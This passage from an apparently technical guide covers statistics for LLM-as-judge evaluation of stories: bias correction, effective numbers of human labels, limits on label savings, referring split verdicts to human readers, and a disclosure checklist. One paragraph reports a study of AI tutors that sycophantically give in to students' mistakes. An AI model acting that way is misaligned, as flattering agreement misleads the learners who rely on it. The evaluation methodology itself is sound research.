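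In this example, 50 prompts' worth of human ratings tell the evaluator more than 1,000 judge differences do (0.14 against 0.20), and the panel's contribution is to improve the human estimate slightly. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the size of that contribution:

effective number of human labels = n/(1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)),

where n of the N items have human labels and ρ is the correlation between the judge and the readers. Here it gives 50/(1 − 0.36 × 0.75) = 68. The panel has saved the cost of readers for 18 prompts.

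Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth the trouble when ρ² is at least 0.4, and not when it is below 0.2. They also suggest collecting at least 30 human labels per condition. Several rules protect the calculation:

- Choose the items for human rating at random. If readers see only the most interesting stories, the estimated bias applies only to those.
- Have readers rate both models' stories for each chosen prompt.
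- Don't adjust the judge's prompt on those items, even informally, because the judge will then look less biased on them than it is elsewhere.

The correction is still needed when a judge agrees closely with readers. When Arawjo ran ordinary significance tests on uncorrected scores from biased judges, false positives on rating scales were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. A small bias is more likely to look statistically significant when the judge's scores contain less noise.

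### Each model needs its own correction

It is tempting to measure a judge's errors once and reuse the result for every model. For pass-or-fail scores, the standard correction is

true pass rate = (observed rate − false-pass rate)/(true-pass rate − false-pass rate).

Correcting two systems' pass rates with the same false-pass rate can widen the worse system's lead, as the earlier example of ornate prose shows. The judge passed 90 per cent of good stories from both systems, but it passed 60 per cent of bad stories from the ornate system and 30 per cent from the other. The ornate system's observed pass rate was 72 per cent, though its true rate was 40. The other system's observed rate was 66 per cent and its true rate was 60. If the evaluator uses the 30 per cent figure for both, the corrected rates are 70 per cent for the ornate system and 60 per cent for the other, so the ornate system's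 lead grows from 6 points to 10. With the right false-pass rate for each system, the formula gives the true rates.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers, using Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma was actually 4.8 points ahead. The judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction shared by both models put it 33 points behind, with an uncertainty interval far from zero. Correcting each model separately with PPI++ put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, which is the right direction but too large a lead. The judge was barely better than guessing at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, and no correction can fully make up for that.

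### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove an upper limit on these savings. For yes-or-no scores, an unbiased method that combines n randomly chosen human labels with any number of judge scores can be at most as precise as n/(1 − ρ²) human labels alone. They also show that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge agrees with the true score at least half the time but no more often than the model being assessed succeeds. Such a judge can therefore at most halve the number of human labels needed.

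A high rate of agreement doesn't raise the limit. Suppose a model succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and the judge correctly identifies 90 per cent of its successes and 90 per cent of its failures. Then ρ² is 0.39, and 100 human labels combined with the judge's scores are worth at most 164 human labels alone. When Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge six models on MT-Bench, the largest possible saving in human labels was below a factor of two for every model.

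The halving result doesn't carry over directly to writing. It requires that the judge be right no more often than the model succeeds, a comparison that makes sense when both are answering the same question. In a comparison of two stories, a model succeeds when readers prefer its story, so two equally good models each succeed 50 per cent of the time, however well they write. Any judge that does better than guessing agrees with the readers more often than that, so the requirement isn't met. Judging a story may also be easier than writing one, which Dorner and colleagues name as a way round their limit.

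The more general limit of 1/(1 − ρ²) still applies, and it is usually stricter for writing. When two models are evenly matched and the judge errs equally often in both directions, ρ is twice the judge's accuracy minus 1.

| Judge picks the readers' choice | 100 human verdicts are worth at most |
|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 104 |
| 73%, the best untrained judge on LitBench | 127 |
| 78%, the best trained one | 146 |
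| 85.4% | 200 |

So a judge would have to match readers on more than 85 per cent of pairs before it could halve the human work. Where single readers often disagree, a judge cannot reach that level unless the evaluator pools several readers' verdicts for each pair, which requires more human work.

These limits apply to estimating an average, such as a win rate. They don't apply to using a judge to find weak stories to discard, or to spot a difference too large for any plausible bias to explain. Dorner and colleagues also note that dividing the items into groups and sampling each separately can save somewhat more.

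### Sending split verdicts to readers

Many evaluators use people only where the judges disagree. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a study of AI tutors that give in to students' mistakes, is a good model because it also checked cases where the judges agreed. The researchers reviewed all 530 cases on which two judges split and a random 100 on which they agreed. They decided that 520 of the split cases were sycophantic. They also overturned the verdict in 10 of the agreed cases, and in all 10 both judges had missed sycophancy. Reviewing only the split cases would have missed this error rate of about 10 per cent among the agreed cases.

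Correlated judges make such errors common, as Kohli's unanimous panels showed. The errors also occur in clear cases. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the Decider's twelve most confident errors on medical answers, all on items that physicians had labeled unanimously. Three LLM judges chose the same wrong answer in at least 30 of their 36 verdicts on these items.

To combine the two kinds of human check, suppose five judges compare 200 pairs of stories. They split on 102 pairs and agree on 98, unanimously choosing A in 70. Readers judge all 102 split pairs and prefer A in 48. If we trust the unanimous verdicts, A's win rate is (48 + 70)/200 = 59 per cent. If readers also judge a random 30 of the unanimous pairs and prefer A in 18, we estimate that A would win about 59 of all 98. A's estimated win rate then falls to (48 + 59)/200, or about 53 per cent, with a standard error of about four points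 for these 200 pairs.

Adding the 30 sampled pairs to the 102 split ones without weighting them would give the wrong answer, because each sampled pair represents more than three unanimous ones. The prediction-powered formulas above also need adjusting, because they assume that every pair had an equal chance of going to readers. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a version for rankings in which earlier results determine which models people compare next.

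Some systems refer cases to a stronger model instead of a person. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) accepts a cheaper judge's verdict only when that judge is confident enough, and passes the rest to stronger judges. On part of Chatbot Arena, this method gave a verdict on nearly 80 per cent of pairs and guaranteed over 80 per cent agreement with people on those pairs. But Dorner and colleagues warn that dropping cases where judges aren't confident introduces a new bias into a comparison of models if judges are less often confident about one model's work.

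Human readers may disagree about stories just as the judges did, so several readers should see each referred pair. If they remain divided, the evaluator can record a tie.

### What to disclose

Published evaluations often leave out the information needed to check them. In Anand's audit of 628 papers, no more than 20 per cent reported whether the researchers had repeated the evaluation, and 46 to 67 per cent reported any kind of uncertainty, depending on who or what coded the papers. Anand also found that a software cache had returned stored answers for 99.8 per cent of repeat runs, which made the judges look perfectly consistent, and that some judges had silently returned empty replies.

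The following list draws on the checklists by Arawjo and Fiedler, with additions for panels and for writing:

- whose judgement the result is meant to predict, and how the evaluator recruited and instructed the readers
- each judge's exact version, prompt and settings, its known training lineage, and any relationship to the models that wrote the texts
- the numbers of prompts, texts, judges and runs, whether caching was off, and how many verdicts were missing, unreadable or tied
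- how the evaluator combined the scores, whether this was settled before seeing the results, and what the plain average gives
- judge-judge, judge-human and human-human agreement on the same texts, measured on single texts within each prompt
- the effective number of judges, and whether it comes from error correlations or from raw ones
- how many texts people rated, how the evaluator chose them, and whether anyone had used them to adjust the judges
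- the difference between models before and after correction, with the judges' error rates for each model separately
- the standard error, and whether it allows for new prompts, new judges and shared bias
- the rule for referring cases to readers, and how many unanimous verdicts the readers checked and overturned
- every judge's score for every text, so that others can repeat the analysis
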